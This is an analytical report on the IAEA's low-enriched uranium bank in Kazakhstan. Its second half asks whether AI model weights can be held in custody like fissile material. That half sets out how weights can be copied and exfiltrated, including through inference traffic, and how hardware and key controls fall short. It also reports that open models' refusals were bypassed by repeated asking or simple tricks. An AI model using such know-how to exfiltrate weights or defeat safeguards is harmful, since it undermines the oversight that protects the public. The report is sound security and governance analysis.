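The agreement lasts ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives notice at least a year before the term ends. The first term expires in January 2027, so the deadline for notice passed in January 2026. Interfax's *Kazakhstan, IAEA sign roadmap for long-term nuclear cooperation through 2036* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed a plan in May 2026 for nuclear cooperation until 2036, so neither seems to want to end the arrangement. If a serious breach by one side forced the bank to leave the country, that side would have to pay for the move.

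The bank costs little to maintain. IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025) puts the bank's expenses that year at €674,000, less than a thousandth of the Agency's total. The fund earned €643,000, all from investing the donors' money. According to Jawerth, the donations should cover the costs until 2036, and they must also pay for recertifying the cylinders so that the uranium can still be shipped.

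### How a country gets uranium out

The release rule is short. The IAEA requires a request to meet five conditions:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant
- the country cannot get LEU from the market, another government or any other source
- the Agency's latest safeguards report found no diversion of the country's declared nuclear material
- the Board is not considering any safeguards problem in the country
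- the country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its peaceful nuclear material and will cover the new LEU

The Director General decides whether a request meets the conditions and keeps the Board informed, but the Board doesn't vote on individual sales. A customer therefore doesn't have to ask a committee of rival governments for its fuel. Fear of having to do so wrecked the plutonium talks. A majority of the Board could still block a sale, because the Board controls its own agenda. It could open a debate about the country's safeguards, and the country would then fail the fourth condition until the debate ended.

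The safeguards test is also lenient in one respect, because it concerns only declared material. Iraq might well have passed it before 1991.

A country that qualifies signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of replacing what it takes. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor. It cannot enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the Agency agrees, and safeguards apply throughout. After the country pays, the Ulba plant prepares the cylinders and ships them by train.

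### A reactor without a supplier

Tavia, an invented country, has one 1,000-megawatt reactor and no enrichment plant. The reactor refuels once a year with 30 tonnes of uranium, the amount in 20 of the bank's cylinders. In January, Tavia's only supplier halts all exports to it over a border dispute. The reactor has enough fuel to run for 14 months, until March of the following year.

The bank sells only to countries that cannot buy elsewhere, so Tavia first has to try every other supplier. Suppose this takes until the end of April. In May, Tavia applies to the Director General, who checks its safeguards record and the Board's agenda and approves the sale. Tavia signs the supply agreement and pays at the end of June.

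The bank guarantees a supply of fuel but doesn't protect the buyer against a high price. In 2010 the Russian reserve of 120 tonnes was worth about $250 million, or roughly $2,100 a kilogram. At that rate Tavia's 30 tonnes would cost a little over $60 million, but uranium and enrichment have both become much more expensive since 2022.

The IAEA must normally give Kazakhstan a list of its exports at least 90 days in advance. It sends the list in July, so the train leaves in October and the cylinders arrive at a fuel factory in November. Kazakhstan could agree to waive the notice, which would save up to three months.

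The factory must still make the hexafluoride into fuel. Workers turn it into uranium oxide powder, press the powder into pellets, bake them, seal them in metal tubes and fasten the tubes into bundles called fuel assemblies. The bank provides none of this. Each reactor design needs its own assemblies, and the safety regulator must approve them.

If Tavia already has a contract with a factory in a friendly country, that factory might finish the assemblies in four or five months, and the reactor would restart in April, only a few weeks late. But if the supplier that cut Tavia off also made its assemblies, another company would have to design, test and license a replacement, which usually takes years. Tavia's 20 cylinders would sit in a warehouse while the reactor stood idle.

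That second case is common among the countries the bank is supposed to help. Bangladesh, Belarus, Egypt and Turkey all chose Russian reactors for their first nuclear power stations, and Russia normally supplies finished assemblies along with the reactor. A bank that stocked assemblies would need a separate reserve for each design. Having several manufacturers promise to make each other's designs would probably be more practical.

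Meanwhile the Agency would use Tavia's money to buy 30 tonnes and refill the bank. This should be easy after a political boycott, since companies that refuse to sell to Tavia can still sell to the IAEA, but it would be hard in a worldwide shortage. Yukiya Amano, the Director General who signed the host agreement, described the bank in the IAEA's *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement* as a remedy for an "unforeseen, non-commercial disruption", and it is currently too small to be much else.

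### An unused reserve

Nobody is known to have drawn on the bank. The Ulba plant said that no country had asked for the uranium since the bank opened in 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The store seems to be in good order. In September 2025, a team of three IAEA staff and three outside experts concluded that the plant had taken all the necessary safety and security measures, though they also recommended improvements, according to the plant's own account in Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025).

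Supporters can fairly reply that a lack of claims does not mean insurance has failed. Fire insurance lets people borrow money and build houses even if the houses never burn. The bank may also prevent some of the disputes it insures against, because a supplier gains less from cutting off a customer who has another source. The IAEA planned from the start for the bank to be used rarely, and frequent uranium sales would compete with the companies the IAEA promised not to disturb.

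Insurance against a fuel cut-off was meant to help limit enrichment, the American government's main concern, but there is no sign that it has. No government has announced that it gave up an enrichment plant because of the bank, and Iran, Brazil and Argentina went on enriching.

The United Arab Emirates comes closest to a success. It renounced enrichment and reprocessing in 2009, built four large reactors and gave $10 million to the bank. But it made that commitment a year before the Board approved the bank and ten years before any uranium arrived, and it received American nuclear cooperation in exchange. The Emirates show that a country can be content to buy its fuel, but the bank cannot have been the main reason.

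If the bank had persuaded a country not to enrich uranium, it would be hard to tell. Governments that decide against building an enrichment plant don't usually publish their reasons, and cheap fuel, American pressure or the cost of the plant could also explain the decision. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence against the bank. The behaviour of countries that do want to enrich is better evidence, and it suggests that fear of a fuel cut-off is seldom their main motive.

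Iran had real grievances about foreign suppliers, but it also wanted the technical prestige, bargaining power and shorter route to a bomb that enrichment gave it, and a fuel reserve cannot supply these. The bank could not have helped Iran in practice anyway, because the Board has had Iran's safeguards under consideration for most of the past two decades. Brazil wants fuel for a nuclear submarine as well as for its power stations, but the bank's uranium is for power reactors only.

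Critics also argue that the market already protects countries against losing their fuel supply. The best-known cut-offs of power-reactor fuel happened around 1980, when the United States stopped supplying India's Tarapur station and South Africa's Koeberg. India then got uranium from France, and South Africa got it through European intermediaries. Neither country would have qualified for the bank, because neither had accepted comprehensive safeguards. Suppliers have mostly cut off countries whose nuclear intentions they distrusted, and the bank's conditions exclude many of those countries.

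Commercial stocks add to the critics' case. The IAEA's *Global Status of Front End Nuclear Fuel Cycle Inventories in 2023* describes how companies have long kept uranium to cover shortfalls. Between 1990 and 2013, stocks and other secondary sources at times met nearly half of the world's annual civil demand. The IAEA's bank could refuel three of the world's roughly 440 reactors once.

The complaint about size seems to me the weakest of these. A boycott would probably affect one small country at a time, and 90 tonnes would give that country up to three years to find another supplier. It is more serious that the bank's uranium needs another processing step before it can be used as fuel, and that few countries that want to enrich uranium are worried about losing their supply. The bank is still cheap enough to keep, at about €0.7 million a year. The donors would have had good value if it made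 even one government's case for an enrichment plant a little harder to argue.

### The Russian and American reserves

Russia proposed its own reserve in September 2007, also meant to cover political disruptions, according to NTI. The Board approved it in November 2009, and a year later Russia had 120 tonnes of LEU in place at Angarsk in Siberia. Russia only had to set aside some of its own uranium, while the IAEA had to raise money, find a host and buy uranium.

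Russia pays for the storage and keeps the uranium until the IAEA asks for it on behalf of a member. The customer pays the market price, and the proceeds refill the reserve, as the IAEA explained in 2010. The enrichment centre at Angarsk, in which other countries can buy shares, is a separate business.

The American reserve began in 2005, when the United States offered to dilute 17.4 tonnes of surplus weapons HEU for reactor fuel. Part of the resulting LEU went to the contractors as payment, and about 230 tonnes became the American Assured Fuel Supply, which the Department of Energy opened to applicants in 2011. The IAEA has no role in this reserve.

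| | IAEA LEU Bank | Angarsk reserve | American Assured Fuel Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner before a sale | IAEA | Russia | United States |
| Size | 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes | About 230 tonnes |
| Who judges a request | Director General | Director General | US Department of Energy |
| Who pays for storage | Mostly Kazakhstan | Russia | United States |
| What the customer pays | Cost of restocking | Market price | Market price |
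| Who could block delivery in practice | Kazakhstan or a transit country | Russia | United States |

A customer in a dispute with Washington could not rely much on the American reserve, and the same is true of Angarsk for a customer in a dispute with Moscow. Russia has promised to deliver when the Director General asks, a stronger commitment than any the United States has made. But the uranium is in Russia, so the IAEA would depend on the government that had caused the problem. This is the best argument for having paid for a separate bank in Kazakhstan, even though the two national reserves are larger.

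Britain offered a cheaper form of insurance that needs no uranium. Under its 2011 proposal, a supplier's government would sign an agreement with the customer and the IAEA, promising not to revoke the export licence for enriched uranium. The promise has a large gap, because the government could still revoke the licence if its own published export standards required it. Each agreement would also last at most three years, far less than a reactor's life. Britain suggested that similar agreements could later cover the manufacture of fuel assemblies, which was the source of Tavia's trouble.

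### Since the invasion of Ukraine

The bank was designed for an emergency in which a supplier cuts off its customers. Russia, which has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, could have caused one after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but for the most part customers began to leave Russia instead. The United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, with exceptions until the end of 2027, and Russia responded by restricting its exports to the United States.

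The European Commission adopted a plan in May 2025 to end Russian energy imports. The Euratom Supply Agency's *ESA Annual Report 2024* (2025) reports that Europe still depends on others for conversion, the step that turns natural uranium into hexafluoride for enrichment. It also reports growing pressure on uranium supply.

None of this entitled any country to draw on the bank. On an ordinary reading, a country that decides to stop buying from Russia has not lost its supply through exceptional circumstances. It can still buy from France, the United States or Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company. The United States could not have applied anyway, because it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement. The market coped, though at a much higher price, which supports the critics who thought it would.

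The bank holds 90 tonnes of uranium but no finished fuel assemblies, so it would not have helped with the hardest problem, which was replacing Russian assemblies. About twenty reactors in the European Union are of Soviet or Russian design, and for years most of them could use only Russian assemblies. Ukraine was able to stop buying Russian fuel in 2022 because it had started testing assemblies from the American company Westinghouse in 2005. Even so, the first Westinghouse fuel for its smaller reactors was not ready until 2023.

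Ukraine's case also exposes a flaw in the release rule. Russian troops have occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station since March 2022, and the Board has repeatedly discussed what this means for safeguards in Ukraine. Read literally, the fourth condition could disqualify Ukraine for a problem that Russia created. A Director General might well interpret the condition more sensibly, but a country planning its energy supply would want a written assurance of that.

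Getting the uranium out of Kazakhstan is also difficult because the country has no access to the open sea. The IAEA has transit agreements with Russia and China, and the French cylinders came in through Russia in 2019. If Russia cut off a European customer today, the shortest route for the replacement uranium would run through Russia. The alternative route through China would require a long sea voyage. Kazakhstan already sends some of its natural uranium west across the Caspian Sea and through Azerbaijan and Georgia. An agreement to send the bank's cylinders the same way would improve the reserve more than adding another 30 tonnes to the store.

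## Can AI model weights be held in custody as fissile material can?

Inspectors can count the 60 cylinders of uranium in Kazakhstan, and nobody can duplicate a cylinder. Model weights are numbers stored in a computer file, which can be copied. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in many successive layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Training adjusts the weights until those predictions are good.

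Running a model takes chips with enough memory, the model's weights, and a fairly short program that does the multiplications. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists a model of about this size, Ant Group's Ling 2.5 1T, among those whose weights anyone can download. A server with eight AI chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, has 1.5 terabytes in total, enough to hold the whole model. A company needs thousands of chips to train such a model and thousands more to serve millions of customers, but a thief who wants it for one hacking operation might need only a server or two.

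A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second moves a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, in just over 13 minutes. An ordinary one-gigabit office connection takes a little over two hours, and a portable drive that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket.

### Comparing the two

| | Fissile material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Rare or almost absent in nature | Scarce only while few groups can afford the training |
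| Copying | Impossible | Exact, quick and nearly free |
| Detectability | Has a known mass and gives off radiation | Look like any other file, or like random noise if encrypted |
| Consumption in use | A reactor or a bomb uses it up | Unchanged by use |
| Making more | Takes the same separative work per kilogram every time | Takes less computing each year for the same ability |
| Harmless form | LEU for uranium, none for plutonium | None that reliably stays harmless |

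Reactors use up fuel, so a custodian can limit a country by releasing only one load at a time. Running a model doesn't use up its weights. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to protect weights in a chip's memory, notes that a deployed model stays the same across millions of requests. A borrower who copies the file during a one-day loan can keep using the copy indefinitely.

But people can use a model without taking its weights out of custody. Arden, the imaginary country with 800 kg of plutonium, would have to move the plutonium from the vault to a reactor to get electricity, but it could get an answer from a model by sending a question to wherever the weights are held. The experts of 1982 could not agree on the release of plutonium. Weights suit custody better in this respect, because a custodian could let people use the model without releasing the weights.

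AI weights are least suited to custody in how they are produced. Better centrifuges make separative work cheaper, but a kilogram of 90% uranium still takes the same amount of it. Better training methods and data reduce the amount of computing needed to train a model of a given capability.

A harmless form of the weights would solve much of the problem, as denaturing was supposed to do for fissile material in 1946. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can usually train the refusals away. Britain's AI Security Institute hardly needed to do this when it tested two open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One of the models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

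Engineers also cannot find the dangerous weights and delete them, because nobody understands well enough what individual weights do. Special training can suppress particular knowledge, but current versions of this "unlearning" can be fragile and can damage other abilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report describes removing harmful material before training as more promising. This can produce open-weight models that lack a dangerous ability and resist attempts to add it, although the filtering makes mistakes and is hard to do at scale. Filtering should work better for biological weapons than for hacking, because a model that is very good at ordinary programming already has many of the skills hacking requires.

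### The books always balance

Measurement error can hide enough plutonium for a bomb in a reprocessing plant's accounts, but weights can be checked exactly. An inspector can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and confirm that all trillion numbers are in place.

Now suppose that a thief copies the file. Arden started with one model, received none, shipped none and still has one, so nothing is unaccounted for:

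1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0

Taking inventory can't reveal the theft of AI weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Registering every authorised copy doesn't help, because the stolen copy isn't on the register. A custodian of weights therefore has to monitor what leaves the building. A custodian of plutonium does this too, but as a supplement to counting the material.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who has taken over the server running a model and wants to smuggle out the weights. The defender has two advantages: the weights are large, and the server should send out only text. The attacker's main advantage is that customers expect to use the model an enormous number of times a day.

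If a site could send out only text, at 100,000 words or parts of words (about 400 kilobytes) per second, an attacker who replaced all of it with stolen weights would need 29 days to extract a terabyte, and customers would notice immediately. If he could disguise only 1% of the traffic, he would need nearly eight years, by which time the model would be worthless. A limit on outgoing data is therefore a real barrier, but it doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a drive or a thief from taking the server, both of which the paper leaves out of its analysis.

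### Holding the only copy

The most literal kind of custody, keeping the single copy of a model in an international vault, is impractical because no single copy exists. By the time a company has a finished model, it also has backups, versions saved during training, compressed versions and versions adapted for particular customers. *CloakLM* describes how companies run the same weights on rented chips, in shared data centres and at sites far apart.

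An inspector can check that a known machine has deleted its copy of the weights. She disconnects it from other machines, fills all of its storage and memory with random data, which can't be compressed, and then reads the data back. If all of it comes back correctly, the machine has no room left for the weights. For a machine with 100 terabytes of storage, filling it takes about 22 hours on a 10-gigabit connection, and reading the data back takes as long again. The test is sound, but it can't detect copies on machines she doesn't know about.

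Inspectors looking for hidden uranium have a milder form of the same problem, because they can calculate the most HEU a plant could have made if they know how much uranium entered it, how much uranium-235 remained in the waste and how many centrifuges were running. They can't use records of a training run to calculate the maximum number of copies of the weights, because the records would be identical whether the developer had made one copy or a thousand.

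I can't see any way to prove after the fact that no other copy of a model's weights exists. The custodian would have to control every connection out of the data centre from before training began. One of the papers on verifying AI agreements estimated that roughly this kind of quarantine was one to five years away. It could work for future models but not for those that companies already have.

### Splitting the key

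A custodian can encrypt the weights and guard the 256-bit key instead of the large file. The key can be split among several parties so that none of them can use it alone. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a line.

Suppose that the key is 7, and that all arithmetic wraps round at 11, as hours do at 12. Choose a random number, say 3, and take the line y = 7 + 3x. Each of three parties gets one point on it:

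- Party A gets y = 10 at x = 1
- Party B gets y = 2 at x = 2 (13 − 11)
- Party C gets y = 5 at x = 3 (16 − 11)

If A and B combine their points, they find that y changed from 10 to 2 in one step. That change of −8 is the same as 3 when numbers wrap round at 11. Going back one step from A's point gives 10 − 3 = 7, the key. Any other pair gets the same result. A alone learns nothing about the key, because each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one line through A's point. A real scheme works the same way but wraps round at a prime number more than 70 digits long. A scheme that requires three parties uses a curve with an x² term instead of a line.

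If any two of the three shares can open the file, two parties can do so without the third's knowledge, but the model can still be recovered if one party loses its share. If all three shares are needed, each party can block the others, and losing one share means nobody can recover the model.

Splitting the decryption key among the parties protects the encrypted weights very well, but it doesn't show that the developer deleted the unencrypted original, so the parties can't be sure they hold the only copy. Protection also ends when they put the key together, because the weights then sit unencrypted in the memory of a machine whose operator can copy them. The parties can't take the key back afterwards. Computing with the weights while they stay encrypted would avoid this, but it has so far been much too slow for large models.

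### Controlling the hardware

A custodian could let the weights be decrypted only inside particular chips. Each chip would contain a secret signing key and use it to sign a statement of exactly what software it was running. The parties would send the decryption key only to a chip whose statement they approved. The chip would decrypt the weights internally and output only the model's answers. Permission could also expire after a day or a million questions, which would give the custodian some control over use as well as storage, whereas a nuclear custodian has no control over use once the material has left the vault.

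*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says such hardware could support international verification by giving countries a basis for "verifiable commitments about model deployment and access". So far this is only a hope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hardware monitoring can't detect every kind of threat and that some versions need specialised chips. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from the protected areas of commercial processors, often with physical access to them. A government with the chips on its territory could try the same in a laboratory.

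Even if chips kept a model's weights perfectly secure, its answers would still get out. A customer can ask the model many questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but making it takes much less work than starting from scratch.

| Form of custody | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the only copy | Any use without the custodian | Use of a copy that nobody declared |
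| Splitting the key | Opening the stored file without enough parties | Use of an unencrypted copy, or copying once the file is open |
| Controlling the hardware | Running the protected file elsewhere, or after permission expires | Use of an undeclared copy, physical attack on the chips, or imitation from the answers |

Under any of the three, somebody else could still train an equally capable model.

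### How well companies guard weights

In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone with access had leaked them online. Meta could not get them back. This was a leak rather than a theft, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says no theft of weights from a leading developer had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. But a competent spy would copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the victim might never know.

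RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for weights, from SL1 to SL5. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no company in 2024 met SL3, which would probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal staff. Stopping a capable government takes SL5. Companies have probably improved since, and in 2025 several tightened their safeguards because they could not rule out that new models had become dangerous. But *AI Security Priorities* still calls protection against the best attackers "one of the hardest problems in AI security", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also doubts that data centres could withstand them.

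Attackers are getting better tools too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users. An international vault connected to any network would have to withstand such attacks from the start, though its guards could use the same models to look for weaknesses.

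### How soon somebody matches a held model

Custody of one model is useful only until someone else has an equally capable one without the same controls. Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up, which is a fair measure of how long custody stays useful.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison using its own index of ability. AISI's tests and a later estimate by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, cover only hacking. CAISI, the US government's testing centre,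 compared one model, GLM-5.2, with earlier closed models in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

| Source | Ability | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 2 to 6 for several leading releases |
| Epoch AI | General | 4 on average since January 2026 |
| CAISI | General | 6 |
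| *How far behind are open models?* | General | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| CAISI | Hacking | 4 |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The trend is unclear. AISI found that the delay was shrinking, but Epoch AI's average of four months is slightly longer than the three months it reported earlier. The gap between public and private tests suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar questions than in real use, so I put more weight on the longer estimates.

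There has been something close to a real trial of keeping weights in custody. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By late September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

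Fasano and colleagues were writing for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and GLM-5.3 may not fully equal Mythos Preview. Still, holding Mythos Preview back gave defenders about five months, which they used well, so a short period of custody can be worth having. Z.ai's two weeks can't have given them much more time than that, since AISI points out that nobody can recall weights after publication.

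These delays start when a closed model becomes available to the public. Raschka notes that companies may have had equally good private models for some time before that, so a custodian who took a model straight from training would have longer before others caught up. Competitors also couldn't train their own models to imitate its answers. MIRI guessed in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer might need a couple of years if China stopped as well.

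### The falling cost of a match

The delay also depends on how expensive it is to catch up. Epoch AI's data include estimates of the number of arithmetic operations used to train some models, alongside each model's score. Three pairs with similar scores show how much less computing the later model used:

| Earlier model (score) | Operations | Later model (score) | Operations | Months between | Reduction |
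|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (142.2) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 8 times |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 6 | 11 times |
| Grok 4 (147.4) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 119 times |

These pairs do not give a reliable annual rate. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the large reduction for Grok 4 probably means that its developer, xAI, used computing lavishly. The figures also leave out failed experiments and the cost of data, and the later developers could learn from what earlier ones had shown was possible. But all three reductions are large. A developer with 1,000 chips, each performing 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (about half the top speed of Nvidia's B200), could repeat Kimi K2.5's training in about five weeks.

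The same level of ability also becomes cheaper to use. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar hacking ability released five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices.

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a bomb's worth of it will be as dangerous in 2050 as it is now. On present evidence, taking one AI model into custody keeps its abilities out of general circulation for about three to ten months after its public release, or perhaps a year or two if other leading developers stop too. To keep them out for longer, a custodian would have to keep taking in new models as developers finished them, or control the means of making them.

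### Chips instead of weights

Many writers on AI policy conclude that chips and data centres are the true counterpart of fissile material. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach because chips are expensive and specialised, and training a leading model requires thousands of them. Chips can't be copied over a network, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it draws so much power and gives off so much heat.

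Few companies can make the chips, either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control, but only one to three companies at many steps in AI chip production. Most of the chips also end up in two countries. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

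Rapid growth in computing capacity helps a custodian who starts late. Bogaart and colleagues report that new capacity doubles every nine months. If that continues, total capacity doubles at about the same rate, so a register of new chips would cover half of the world's capacity after nine months and three-quarters after eighteen, even if no older chips were ever found.

Chips are not quite like fissile material, though, because training a model does not use them up. They are closer to centrifuges, and controlling them resembles the international operation of nuclear plants that the United States proposed in 1946. It also has the weakness that centrifuges exposed in that plan, because the plant needed for a given result keeps getting smaller.

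MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 chips would pass that limit in six days and 100 chips in about two months. A thousand chips and their cooling need about 2 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Inspectors could easily find a data centre built to train the world's best model, but a hidden one built only to match last year's best would be much harder to spot. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and MIRI warns that advances in these methods could make the agreement less effective. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* accepts that its case for controlling chips would weaken if algorithms improved a lot or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

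Chips are still the better thing to control if the aim is to prevent anyone from making a model more powerful than existing ones. Controlling chips does much less against a model whose weights have already escaped. A single eight-chip server can run a trillion-parameter model, so inspectors would have to track chips in groups that small.

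## Which lessons from nuclear custody have been drawn for AI, and do they hold?

Most people who apply nuclear history to AI want to control chips, data centres or training rather than weights. The usual starting point is Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 study of the Baruch Plan. Its nine lessons are mostly about politics, and none is a design for an agency. They include that radical proposals can become official policy, that supporters who care mainly about national power may be essential allies, and that governments tend to muddle through on poor information.

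Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology, and one of them matters a great deal for custody. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. Russia could sell weapons-grade uranium because it had far more than it needed, but a government that always wants a better model has no such surplus.

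### Agencies, treaties and joint laboratories

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency to check how countries regulate their AI companies, and a Secure Chips Agreement to deny advanced chips to countries that fail the check. Companies would keep their weights. Belfield also wants the United States and its allies to train the most powerful models in a joint project with industry. Agreements with adversaries are the last of that project's five phases.

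Other writers would give the largest training runs to an international laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several such plans. In one, only a multinational consortium could train models with more than 10²⁴ operations. In another, a joint laboratory would take over at 10²³, and nobody could go beyond 2.5 × 10²⁵. These plans come closest to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. Nobody would have to surrender weights to the laboratory, because it would have made them itself. But companies have already published the weights of models trained with several times 10²⁴ operations.

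The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI takes its name from the 1946 plan but adopts little of its content. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, by its coordinator, Guerreschi (2025), calls for a global federal organisation. An assembly modelled on the American Constitutional Convention of 1787 would design it, with more say for powerful countries. Guerreschi blames the failures since 1946 on ordinary treaty negotiation. This explanation is hard to accept for the Baruch Plan, because an assembly would have faced the same disputes over foreign ownership and which side would act first. The announcement does not mention model weights.

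### What MIRI's draft does with weights

The draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 lets owners keep running models made before the agreement, and does not require anyone to deposit or delete weights. It counts any further training of these models as "post-training" and limits each run to 10²³ operations. MIRI accepts that people will keep using weights that companies have already released, but thinks governments can stop anyone from changing them much.

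That looks optimistic, because clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, may stay unmonitored. MIRI calculates that such a cluster performs 10²² operations in 7.3 days. At that rate, it would reach the limit for modifying an old model in 73 days.

For new models, the draft comes closer to custody. A training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agency may then ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and for the finished model. The draft does not specify how long the agency may keep them, and it is not entirely clear who else would get them. One article denies countries access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but another obliges the agency to give the United States and China all the information it receives that bears on compliance, which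 might well include a copy of a rival's model.

Draft AI treaties also differ over the veto. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China form the governing council and decide by consensus, so either could block a special inspection of its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version from If Anyone Builds It, has a council of fifteen that approves inspections by majority vote. Both drafts also permit attacks on illegal AI projects as a last resort, citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. In 1946, American officials considered using the same justification to get around the veto.

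As of 2026, few proposals would put weights themselves in international custody. The experts who contributed to *AI Security Priorities* ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth among the most important projects in AI security, as a protection against theft and misuse. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, includes escrow among its speculative ideas, but for resources in general. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes quarantining weights so that inspectors can watch every running copy and learn how people are using a model. None of these works describes an international body that would hold a model and decide when to give it back.

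### Objections to the nuclear model

Several specialists in nuclear policy have advised against copying the nuclear model for AI. *Going Nuclear?*, by Backovsky and Bryson, summarises their objections: nuclear controls grew mostly out of crises, the routes to disaster are less clear for AI, and digital systems spread more easily. Backovsky and Bryson reply that computing needs chips, buildings and power, which require much the same protection as a nuclear plant, and that the IAEA works because it combines technical skill with political independence.

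Their point about chips and buildings supports inspecting data centres but gives little support to the custody of a file. Independence matters more for a custodian. Bryson was one of the first experts appointed to the Global Partnership on AI, a 29-member body that grew out of a French and Canadian initiative. The partnership's terms of reference exclude national defence and the development of high-level norms, so it could hardly take charge of a model dangerous enough to need secure storage.

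Governments have shown little interest in anything stronger. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, UN members did not mention an AI agency and asked only for a proposal for a coordinating office (Chesterman 2026, *Silicon Sovereigns*).

The political scientist Robert Trager made a broader objection in CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* He knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit a technology they considered very important for their security and could not replace with another weapon. The nuclear cases are consistent with his observation, since Kazakhstan and Russia gave up only uranium they did not need for their security.

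These objections count against a grand treaty more than against a small deposit scheme. The nuclear record offers five practical lessons for designing such a scheme.

### Move before rivals have programmes

Stalin's crash programme was ten months old when Baruch presented his plan. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had warned Churchill of an arms race in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, so the Americans could have made an earlier offer. MIRI similarly argues that the longer governments wait to act on AI, the more chips they will have to find, and the more likely it is that some will be in secret state facilities.

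According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet Union already had a bomb programme during the war, and Hiroshima only accelerated it. Even Bohr was too late to prevent a rival programme, though he might have reached Stalin before it became urgent. It is also too late to prevent rivals from developing any AI ability that exists today, because American and Chinese companies are only months apart, but it may not be too late for superintelligence.

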